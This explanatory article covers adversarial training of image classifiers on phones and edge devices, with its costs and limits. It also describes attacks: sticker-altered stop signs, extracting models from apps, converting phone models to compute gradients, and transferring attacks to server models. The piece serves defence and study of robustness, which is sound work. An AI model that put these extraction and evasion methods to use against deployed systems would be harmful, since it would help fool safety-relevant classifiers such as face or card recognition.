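# Adversarial training on phones and edge devices without sending data to the cloud

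## Adversarial training, edge devices and the reason the data stay local

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. During training, a program alters each example to mislead the network as much as it can, and the network learns from the altered examples. The method took its present form in 2017, and most defences that survive serious testing still build on it. Researchers developed it on servers, using public collections of images. An edge device is a phone, camera, vehicle computer, sensor or microcontroller that runs a model where the data are produced. It differs from a server in memory, power and who owns the data.

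### An altered stop sign

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made one from a real stop sign by attaching a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. A person would still see a stop sign, but a road-sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". The classifier gave this label in every image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. To design the stickers, the team used a computer to search for the pattern that pushed the classifier hardest towards the wrong label, on average over many distances and angles, with a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

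They had built that classifier themselves, though, and a classifier is only one part of a car's driving system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. They used transfer attacks, designing the stickers against publicly available models and then testing them on cars whose software they could not inspect. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, 28 showed no effect, yet some functions of some cars failed 100% of the time. The overall success rate was probably low partly because these cars, once they detect a sign, keep it in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible. The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that is not there, because one success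 is enough. The threat is real but varies by car and function, and the 84.8% figure is not the chance that a car runs a stop sign.

Most work on defences uses a simplified version of the problem, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but no colour value by more than a perturbation limit, written ε. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A sticker breaks this rule because it changes a few pixels by much more than ε. Robustness within ε is therefore a measurable stand-in for the broader robustness people want.

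### The objective, and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a number for how wrong the model's answer is, small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

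Here x is an input, y its correct label, 𝒟 the source of the data and δ the attacker's change. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most harm while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights for which even the worst permitted change does little harm. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no permitted change can make the model misclassify it, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training programs approximate it by running an attack.

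The cheapest approximation is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The program computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. A single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

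PGD-k (projected gradient descent with k steps) takes smaller steps and repeats them:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π brings any value more than ε from the original image back within that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8.

In each training step, the program takes a batch of labelled images and shifts each one to a random point within the limit. It runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. It then moves every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss and applies the limit. A value that was 100 in the original and 103 after the random start might go to 105, then 107, then 108, because 109 would exceed the limit. After seven rounds the program has its adversarial images,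 and the weights are still unchanged. It then makes one more forward and backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates them once. For the next batch, it generates new adversarial images using the updated weights.

That is eight forward and backward passes, or k + 1 in general, where ordinary training needs one. The number of model updates is the same.

To see whether seven crude steps could stand in for a true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended in many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They also cited Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for improving the weights. The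 theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, so the case for the method rests on the steady fall in adversarial loss during training.

### Robust accuracy needs the name of an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it depends heavily on which attack. These are the results that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single CIFAR-10 model, always with the same limit of 8:

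| Attack | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD-7, made against an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD-7, made against a separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, made against the model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, made against the model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, made against the model itself | 45.8% |

An advertisement could truthfully call this model 86% robust. The bottom three rows show white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's structure and weights. That is a fair assumption for a model on a phone, since attackers can often extract models from apps.

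Weak tests misled researchers as well as readers about how robust models were. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they maximise. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Mądry's model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while another defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

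That last model still scored 89.48% against one of the PGD versions on its own. An attack that follows gradients fails when there is no usable gradient, which can happen even if the network isn't robust. If the network assigns almost all its probability to one class, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Researchers call this gradient masking. Because of it, any low-compute training method's success against FGSM or a short PGD run is suspect until someone has run a stronger test.

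Adversarial training has improved a good deal since 2017, but robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, with ordinary models for the same tasks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Across all 98 robust models in that ranking, clean accuracy is on average 12 points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. The most robust model is also very large for such small images, with 94 layers at sixteen times the standard width.

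### From kilobytes to tens of gigabytes

"Edge device" covers machines that differ in memory by a factor of several hundred thousand. The smallest are microcontrollers, the single-chip computers in sensors and appliances. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives their typical working memory as 32 to 512 kB and their typical power use as milliwatts or less, and notes that they often lack hardware for fractional numbers. Two boards listed in *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) have 256 and 384 kB, while a small Linux board such as Google's Coral has 1 or 4 GB. According to the same survey, devices in these lower classes can run models at or near real time but are poorly equipped to train them.

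A poorly equipped device can still train a model. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a complete training run on 90 images that took about nine minutes and drew 0.5 to 0.6 watts during computation. The training was ordinary, not adversarial, and the dataset was several hundred times smaller than CIFAR-10.

Phones have more memory by comparison, but apps can use only a small part of it. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) reports that makers advertise 8 to 12 GB, while a single app can typically use 512 MB at most. A laptop sold with 32 to 64 GB often has 10 GB or less to spare for training. Phones are also much slower than servers. *Breaking On-device Training Memory Wall* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared chips on one small language model and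 reported 198 queries per second for a high-end phone processor from 2022 and 25,404 for a server GPU.

The most powerful edge devices are very different from phones. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which go into robots and other machines, share one pool of memory between the main processor and the graphics processor. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) covers training on boards that draw up to 60 watts, and excludes smaller devices on the ground that training on them is impractical. The newest board, Jetson Thor, has 128 GB of memory and draws up to 130 watts (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*). For cars, NVIDIA sells a developer kit with 64 GB of memory and a system power of 350 watts. Papers that report training "on the edge" frequently use one of these machines, and their results are almost no guide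 to what a phone can do.

### Why not upload the data?

People give several reasons for training on the device and tend to run them together, although different things would satisfy each.

Privacy is the obvious reason to keep data on the device. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had in mind all the photographs a person takes and everything they type, including passwords. Removing names gives limited protection, because someone can match an "anonymised" dataset against others. The law can also prevent sharing even when the data's owner is willing, as might happen with a hospital's scans. Li and colleagues cite tightening privacy regulation as one reason central collection has become harder.

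Bandwidth is a weaker reason to keep data local than it was. McMahan and colleagues assumed uploads of 1 MB per second or less, whereas Xue and colleagues now give 5 to 10 MB per second as typical. Bandwidth still matters for battery-powered sensors, where Somvanshi and colleagues regard the energy needed for constant streaming as prohibitive. They also cite delay, but that is a reason to run the model locally rather than to train it there, since a car can't wait for a distant server to identify a sign but can wait a day for better weights.

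Another reason to train on the device is to adapt the model to the user's data. The photographs on a phone differ from those on public websites, and chat messages differ from Wikipedia articles. These differences matter more than usual in adversarial training, because the program builds its attacks by altering the training inputs, and the model learns to resist changes to inputs like those.

I think adaptation is the reason on which the whole enterprise depends.

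A manufacturer that cares only about privacy can collect no user data, train a robust model on public images and ship it without further training on the device. Local adversarial training is justified when the local data would also improve the model.

### Federated learning

One device rarely holds enough data to train a good model alone. Federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues introduced, pools the learning without pooling the data. In each round t the server picks a random set of devices, called clients, and sends them the current weights. Each client k trains on its own n_k examples, usually for several passes, and returns its new weights. The server then averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data:

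$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where n is the total number of examples those clients hold. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights can give a useless one, but averaging works surprisingly well when both start from the same point, and the server ensures this by sending everyone the same weights. The method has to cope with uneven data, since no user's photographs are typical of everybody's. It also keeps only the raw data at home: Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, warn that an observer can sometimes reconstruct private inputs from the updates. Federated adversarial training is the same procedure with PGD steps inside each client's local training.

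### The conflict

Robustness requires large models. To classify points correctly, a network has to draw a boundary between them, but to do so robustly it also has to keep that boundary out of a small box around every point, which makes the boundary far more complicated. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned well from ordinary examples could end up giving the same answer to every input when trained with PGD.

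*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model with one that needs five times the memory, both trained with federated adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the larger model raised clean accuracy from 66.57% to 79.74%, but robust accuracy only from 54.33% to 56.76%. On Caltech-256, a harder set of images with many more classes, clean accuracy rose from 25.64% to 46.56% and robust accuracy from 13.49% to 19.76%. The extra memory therefore mostly restored clean accuracy that the small model had lost through adversarial training. That is still a strong reason to want the extra memory, because the small model misclassified a third of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and few people would accept that error rate on their own photographs.

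The phone has half a gigabyte of memory for training and a processor far slower than a server's, and the data may not leave the device. Training needs much more memory than running the same model, because the program must keep the activations, the network's intermediate results, until it has computed the gradients. If the activations do not fit, the program can use memory swapping, which moves data between working memory and slower storage. PGD-7 requires this swapping eight times per batch, compared with once for ordinary training.

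## How attackers use a model stored on a device

Anyone who installs a phone app that includes a model gets a copy of that model on hardware they own and can examine for as long as they like. A white-box attacker, who can see inside the model, is therefore the normal assumption for an edge device. The same assumption is pessimistic for a model on a company's server, because outsiders can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot look inside it.

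### Why the model is not a secret

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how well app makers protect their models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from three app stores in the United States and China and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) shipped the model without encryption. Encryption often failed too, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. The team recovered models from 66% of the apps that used encryption. Eighteen of the recovered models were used in 347 apps, because many app makers license the same recognition software. The researchers deliberately used simple tools and regard their figures as a lower bound.

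*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 tool that extracted and reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) continues earlier research on recovering models that developers have compiled into program code. In a 2024 study of more than 200,000 Android apps, however, the more advanced extraction techniques frequently failed outside the laboratory. Defenders still can't rely on such failures, because one successful attacker can pass the model on to everyone else.

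An old rule in computer security is that a defence should still work when the attacker knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this rule to neural networks and finds no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, it was most likely badly designed, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats such a result as a warning sign. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the rule beyond images, to instructions hidden in text that a language model reads.

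On a phone, the rule means that the weights themselves have to provide the protection, so that the model still answers correctly when an attacker has read all of them. Adversarial training is meant to achieve this, and *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) describes it as the defensive counterpart to white-box attacks. Encryption may delay an attacker, but a claim that the model is robust shouldn't depend on it.

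### The first surveys of Android and iPhone apps

For *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen collected 62,822 apps from Google Play and found 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, in 101 of the apps. Few of the models were original, since 182 were identical copies from a Google vision toolkit and 43 of the other 85 closely resembled networks available in a public library.

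The researchers picked ten of those 43 models and ran transfer attacks on them from the public networks they resembled. All ten made mistakes. On average, 23% of the altered images succeeded, compared with 7% when the attack started from a randomly chosen public network. The success rate was higher for models that more closely resembled their public network, ranging from 4% for a model that judges whether fruit has gone bad to 57% for one that identifies skin cancers and was almost a copy of the network it came from. The percentages for individual models are rough because each was tested with only ten images. The survey also cites an earlier count in which 47 of 120 popular deep-learning apps had any protection.

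iPhones looked safer, because Apple's Core ML format withholds a model's weights from outsiders. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, examined 2,907 iPhone apps, partly chosen because they were likely to contain models, and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. They attacked ten Core ML models whose developers had released an equivalent model in the Android version of the same app. Adversarial examples made against the Android models fooled the iPhone models 70% of the time, almost as often as they fooled the Android models themselves (72%). The 2021 method reached 34% on the eight models where it could be used.

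This weakness affects a minority of iPhone models. The team found exact Android copies of 332 of the 1,883. In 270 of those pairs, both apps used the same framework, so the iPhone model was not in Core ML. The Android copies exposed the weights of the other 62, which were roughly a tenth of the Core ML models in the sample. A closer study of 226 iPhone models found that developers had added protection to only 24 of the Android counterparts, by compressing or disguising them.

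### Formats that cannot compute gradients

The Android survey relied on public look-alikes because gradients are hard to compute on phone models. FGSM and PGD get their gradient from a backward pass through the network. A TensorFlow Lite file contains the network's structure and weights, but the software that runs it makes only forward passes, which are all it needs to classify a photograph. Preparing a model for the phone can also turn fractional numbers into 8-bit integers and replace standard operations with ones tuned for mobile chips, and training software often has no gradient for these.

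Attackers therefore used substitute models, and the modest success rates of these attacks made phone models look more robust than they were. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how much the missing gradients mattered in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. They obtained 244 TensorFlow Lite models from 173,905 Google Play apps and tried to convert them into a form that supports gradients. Existing tools converted 16 of them, while the team's own program converted 92.6%, and in most cases the converted model's outputs were almost identical to the original's. Attack success rose from 10.23% with substitute models to 89.03% with converted ones, and the changes to the inputs were a hundred times smaller.

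An inference-only format has the same effect as gradient masking, so if a developer tests a model only in its phone format, the format alone can make its robust accuracy look misleadingly high. The test needs a version that supports gradients, preferably with the same rounded weights as the one that ships. The 89.03% figure is for models that app makers had sold or given away, and it doesn't show how an adversarially trained model would perform.

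### The server model behind the compact one

Many models on phones are smaller versions of a model that the same company runs on its servers. The company may use the larger model to detect spam or uploaded pictures that break its rules, so some people have good reason to fool it. Without the larger model's weights, an attacker typically needs thousands of queries to find one adversarial example, and the company can ban accounts that behave suspiciously.

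Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured how much a published compact model helps such an attacker. They built 19 pairs of server and device models using six ways of making a model efficient, including quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) and pruning (removing connections). The images came from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection with larger pictures and 1,000 classes. The team made adversarial examples on the device model, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tried them on the server model. They compared the damage with that of a direct white-box attack:

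$$\text{relative fooling rate}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{device}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{server}}}$$

All three terms are accuracies of the server model, measured on unaltered images, on adversarial examples made with the device model, and on adversarial examples made with the server model itself. Suppose the server model correctly classifies 95% of unaltered images, 35% of the examples made with the device model and 5% of those made with the server model. The transfer rate is (95 − 35)/(95 − 5), or 67%. In the worst cases, Hong and colleagues found a transfer rate of 100%, so having the device model was as useful to the attacker as having the server model. Attackers who combined the device model with queries to the server needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries.

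The more closely the phone model resembled the server model, the better the attacks transferred. Companies want the two to be similar because deriving the phone model from the server model takes little work and keeps it accurate. They could remove the danger by training the phone model separately, on other data and with another architecture, but they would have to maintain two training pipelines and would probably get a less accurate phone model. Hong and colleagues propose a compromise that takes less work: fine-tuning the phone model until it resembles the server model less. According to the paper's introduction, transfer fell by 50 to 80% and attackers needed 2 to 10 times more queries, though the abstract gives larger benefits. The method aims only to make the server model no easier to attack than before the release. The phone model remains open to white-box attack, and an adversarial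 example made on one user's copy also works on every identical copy.

### Hiding the model or making it robust

Most research on protecting deployed models is about hiding them better. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues covers 71 works from 2019 to 2025: ten earlier surveys, 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. Six of the attack papers concern adversarial attacks. By the reviewers' count, none of the defence papers addresses these attacks, and about two thirds of them are about protecting the model as intellectual property.

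That zero is little evidence about adversarial training, because the review covers models that are already running and excludes federated and distributed training. A company can defend a phone by training a robust model on its servers and then shipping it, but a paper about this would normally belong to the literature on training. The reviewers' search for attacks also included the word "adversarial", while their search for defences named techniques such as trusted execution and obfuscation and left out "adversarial training" and "robustness". The categories also overlap. The conversion study by Zhou and colleagues counts as an intellectual-property attack, although its purpose was to enable adversarial attacks. The finding is still useful as a description of one research community, which has concentrated on theft and left the study of attacks that cause wrong answers to others. An earlier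 survey of microcontrollers, included in the review, lists adversarial training among the few defences light enough for such devices. That makes sense for a model trained elsewhere, since a robust network takes no longer to run than an ordinary one of the same design.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), sort the defences for phone models into four kinds:

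| Defence | How it works | Examples of reported cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Disguises the structure and weights | About 20% and 28% more working memory in two tools | The model must still compute the right answers, and while it runs it exposes clues to its contents |
| Authorization | Makes the model work only inside its own app | 449 milliseconds longer to start, on average | The check runs in code that an attacker can alter |
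| Trusted hardware | Runs all or part of the model in an isolated area of the chip | 5 to 28% longer wait for a language model's first output | No widely adopted system supports all the formats and chips in use |
| Watermarking | Lets the owner prove that a copy is stolen | Up to 12.76% lower clean accuracy when labelled data are missing | Converting or repackaging the copy can spoil the proof |

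Obfuscation is the only defence against adversarial attacks in their classification, and it helps by making the weights harder to read. One of the tools only reduced weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52%. Even perfect secrecy would not be enough, because attackers can run the app on their own phones and record its answers, with no server to count the queries. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a black-box study that attacked ten real apps this way, with an average success rate of 66.6%.

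A serious objection to all these success rates is that an attacker who has the model must still get an altered input into somebody else's phone. The 2026 review by Huang and colleagues lists this as an open problem for attackers, because the phone's owner normally decides what the camera captures, and tampering with an app already on the victim's phone is difficult and detectable. In the iPhone study, Hu and colleagues fooled two real apps, one that guesses a person's gender and one that identifies birds, but they fed in the images themselves and did not investigate remote attacks.

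A copy of the model is most useful to an attacker who also supplies its input. A birdwatcher has little to fear from a stranger who has the bird model, because the birdwatcher takes the photos. But the models that Sun and colleagues extracted were mostly for face recognition, reading identity and bank cards, detecting malware, and checking that a camera sees a live person and not a photograph. In those uses, the person supplying the input may well be the attacker. Road signs fall in between. Anyone can put a sticker on one, but most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect.

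These studies also assume that the model has finished training. According to Huang and colleagues, research on the security of AI in phone apps has not yet examined training on the device. A phone that trains a model keeps gradients, weight updates and the user's data in memory along with the model, so someone who can read that memory learns more than they would from the finished model. In federated training, a malicious participant could also tamper with the shared model.

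## What adversarial training costs in memory, time and energy

Training with PGD-10 takes 11 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training, because each training step needs ten rounds of passes for the attack and one for the update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that ten attack steps are common practice on CIFAR-10. Eleven is a fair working figure for the increase in time, but memory use hardly depends on the number of attack steps.

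### Counting the passes more carefully

A backward pass carries the gradient from layer to layer back towards the input and calculates how each layer's weights should change. These two jobs take roughly equal compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) count a backward pass as two forward passes in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, so an ordinary training step takes as much compute as three forward passes.

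An attack step changes the pixels but not the weights, so it needs only the gradient with respect to the input and takes 2 units. Ten attack steps and one update take 23 units, or 7.7 times an ordinary step. The total is this low only if the program skips the weight gradients during the attack. If it computes and discards them, the total is 33 units, again 11 times an ordinary step.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes nine times the compute of ordinary training. Their loss, TRADES, penalises the model when its outputs for the clean and altered images differ, so each update has to process both. One clean pass to record the output (1 unit), ten attack steps (20) and a double update (6) total 27 units, compared with three for an ordinary update.

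Measured times fit this arithmetic fairly well. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained small networks on a data-centre GPU to forecast weather, electricity load and household energy use. The whole job took 4.3 to 5.4 times as long with ten-step attacks as with single-step attacks. The predicted ratio is 4.6 from counting units and 5.5 from counting passes.

### What fills the memory

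*Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) divides training memory into three parts: the model's weights, the values the update rule needs (a gradient for every weight and usually one or two running averages of past gradients), and the activations.

ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 26 million weights and produces 16 million activations per image, according to Li and colleagues. At four bytes a number, the weights take 104 MB, and storing a gradient and a running average for each weight raises that to 312 MB. The activations take 64 MB per image, and the program keeps them for every image in the batch, so a batch of 32 needs about 2 GB for activations, or 87% of the total. *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022) gives a share of over 95% for several families of image and language networks.

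A device that only runs a model can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. *Enabling Deep Learning on Edge Devices* (2022) found that training took 2.7 to 3 times the computation of running the same model, but 47 to 103 times the peak memory.

Networks designed for phones do not solve the memory problem, because their designers mostly cut the number of weights. In *TinyTL*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2020) found that a version of MobileNetV2, a popular phone network, had 4.3 times fewer weights than ResNet-50, but its activations took only 1.1 times less space. Memory estimates vary a lot between papers. Cai and colleagues put the training memory of MobileNetV2 at close to 1 GB for a batch of 16, while Li and colleagues give about 8 GB for a batch of 32, and the larger batch explains only a factor of two. The papers agree much more closely on which part of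 the memory is largest.

Additional attack steps add little to peak memory, because the program can free the activations of one step before it starts the next. In the forecasting experiments, peak GPU memory was practically the same with one attack step as with ten (977 MB for both on the weather data). It was 1.3 to 2.6 times as high as in ordinary training. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the increase to the altered inputs and their gradients, which the attack holds in memory. Some of it may instead come from the pool of models they also kept on the GPU.

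### The attack needs the weights, the update needs the activations

The two halves of the backward pass draw on different stored values. Cai and colleagues show this for a simple layer that multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, giving the output a′ = aW + b. When the backward pass reaches this layer, it already has the gradient of the loss L with respect to a′. It then computes

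$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a'}\,W^{T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=a^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a'}$$

An attack uses only the left-hand formula, which passes the gradient back towards the input and contains the weights but not the activations. The activations appear in the right-hand formula, which gives the weight gradient. In principle, an attack step can therefore do without most of the stored activations that make training use so much memory.

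To send a gradient back through a nonlinear layer, the program must store some information from that layer. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so the program only has to remember which numbers were negative. That takes one bit per activation instead of 32. Smoother functions such as sigmoid and swish require the full values, and robust models often use them. Bartoldson and colleagues used a form of swish in all their networks. Debenedetti and colleagues cite earlier findings that smooth functions improve robustness, but the one they tested, GELU, needed about 1.5 times the memory of ReLU.

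The same two formulas explain why a popular way to save memory on small devices fails for adversarial training. Many programs adapt a model by training only its last layer and freezing the rest. The backward pass can then stop almost immediately, and the device doesn't have to store the frozen layers' activations. Cai and colleagues calculated that, with batches of eight images, this method needs 31 MB and training a whole small phone network needs 391 MB. Last-layer training is less accurate when the new images are unlike the old ones. On a collection of car photographs, it reached 50.9% accuracy, while full training reached 90.2%.

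Training time falls as well. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained a language model on an iPhone 17 Pro with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. Adding these matrices to only the last 18 of the model's 36 blocks cut training time by 40%, because the backward pass stopped halfway.

An attack can't stop halfway. It has to find out how the loss depends on each pixel, so the gradient has to travel through every layer to the image, frozen or not. In units of one forward pass, and ignoring the small cost of the added matrices or the last layer itself, the costs are roughly these:

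| What the device trains | Ordinary step | PGD-10 step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 3 | 23 | 7.7 |
| LoRA matrices in every block | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| Last layer only | 1 | 21 | 21 |

Freezing everything but the last layer removes two thirds of the computation in ordinary training but only 9% in PGD-10 training. When only the last layer is trained, PGD-10 training takes 21 times as much computation as ordinary training. The gap can be wider still, because ordinary training can run each photograph through the frozen layers once, save the result and reuse it in every later round. Adversarial images change from round to round, so their results can't be reused.

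Checkpointing also saves memory by keeping activations only at selected points and recomputing the others during the backward pass. On the iPhone, it lowered peak memory by 22 to 47%, depending on text length, and slowed training to between 77 and 85% of its former speed. If the attack steps use checkpointing too, the device has to recompute activations 11 times per batch.

### Large models and swapping

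Using a small network reduces these demands but can also reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Tang and colleagues, a network with three convolutional layers needed a fifth of the memory of VGG16, an older 16-layer design, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower and its robust accuracy 2 points lower.

Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained 320 models, using more than ten thousand GPU hours, and then fitted a separate model to predict their robust accuracy from the training settings. The settings that seemed to matter most were whether the training set included synthetic images, the choice of loss, and the number of weights in the network. With synthetic images, the choice of loss made less difference and network size mattered more.

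Yet more computation improved robustness very little. In their fit, the best accuracy under AutoAttack grows with the 0.01 power of the computation, so ten times the computation would take a model from 60% to about 61.4%. They present this as bad news, since better hardware alone can't make models robust. For a phone it is partly good news, because using a tenth of the computation should also lose very little accuracy. The fit is limited evidence for this, though, because its smallest network had 36 million weights, and the loss of clean accuracy that Tang and colleagues found occurs in much smaller networks.

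Bartoldson and colleagues tested networks with 6 to 316 million weights and found that earlier record-setting models had a poor balance of model size and training data for the computation they used. With the same amount of training computation as the previous best model, they raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one percentage point with a model a third of the size. A smaller model suits an edge device, which has to run it after training, but it needs more training images to make up for its size, and one person's phone does not hold that many. Their best model reached 74% after training on 300 million synthetic images, which took over 10²¹ operations. A recent phone chip that Tang and colleagues list at 2.1 trillion operations per second would need about 15 years at full speed to do the same training.

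Training VGG16 on small CIFAR-10 images is a relatively realistic case for a phone, and Tang and colleagues put the memory it needs at 302 MB for batches of 64. Training ResNet34 on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels needs 1,130 MB for batches of only 32.

When a training job does not fit in memory, the device can swap some of the data to disk. *BitTrain* (Hosny, Neseem and Reda, 2021) describes this process on a Jetson Nano, a small board whose processor and GPU share 4 GB of memory. The operating system moves the activations of the earliest layers to disk first, because they have gone unused for longest, and has to fetch them again when the backward pass reaches those layers. If the board has no swap space, the system kills the training job.

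In a rough calculation for VGG16, swapping data to and from storage takes up most of the training time. If other apps leave 60 MB of memory free, the lower limit that Tang and colleagues assume in this case, about 242 MB has to go out to storage and back in each forward and backward pass. The Jetson TX2, one of the boards they list, moves 1.5 GB per second to and from storage, so the round trip takes about 0.3 seconds. PGD-10 requires 11 round trips per batch, which take 3.5 seconds in total. The arithmetic for the same batch takes well under a second at the board's rated speed, so a faster processor would barely help.

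The length of the delay depends on storage speed. Several laptop and desktop chips on the list have storage links of 16 GB per second, which would cut the 3.5 seconds to a third of a second, but the two phone chips have 1.5 GB per second, like the TX2. Tang and colleagues also attribute some of the delay to driver software, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation may overstate the amount of data swapped, because it assumes that an attack step stores as much as an update does, and a program that used the ReLU shortcut could swap much less. Tang and colleagues' own timings come from simulated devices, with speeds and memory sizes taken from specifications and a random 0 to 20% of each device's memory available for training. To avoid swapping, they train the network one module at a time so that each module fits in memory.

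### An estimate for a Jetson board

Published times for PGD-10 training on an edge device are hard to find, but one can estimate them from a related experiment. Sundaresha and Shanbhag (2024), in *Growing Efficient Accurate and Robust Neural Networks on the Edge*, trained networks on a Jetson Xavier NX, a board with 8 GB of memory. To make the networks robust to natural corruptions such as snow, blur and image compression, rather than to attacks, they used AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of distorted copies of each image. Training VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, on CIFAR-10 this way took more than two days.

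According to Sundaresha and Shanbhag, training with this kind of augmentation takes three to four times as long as ordinary training. Ordinary training of the same network should therefore take about 12 to 16 hours. Multiplying by 7.7 gives roughly four to five days for PGD-10, and multiplying by 11 gives five and a half to seven. These estimates are probably low, since the starting figure is "more than" two days.

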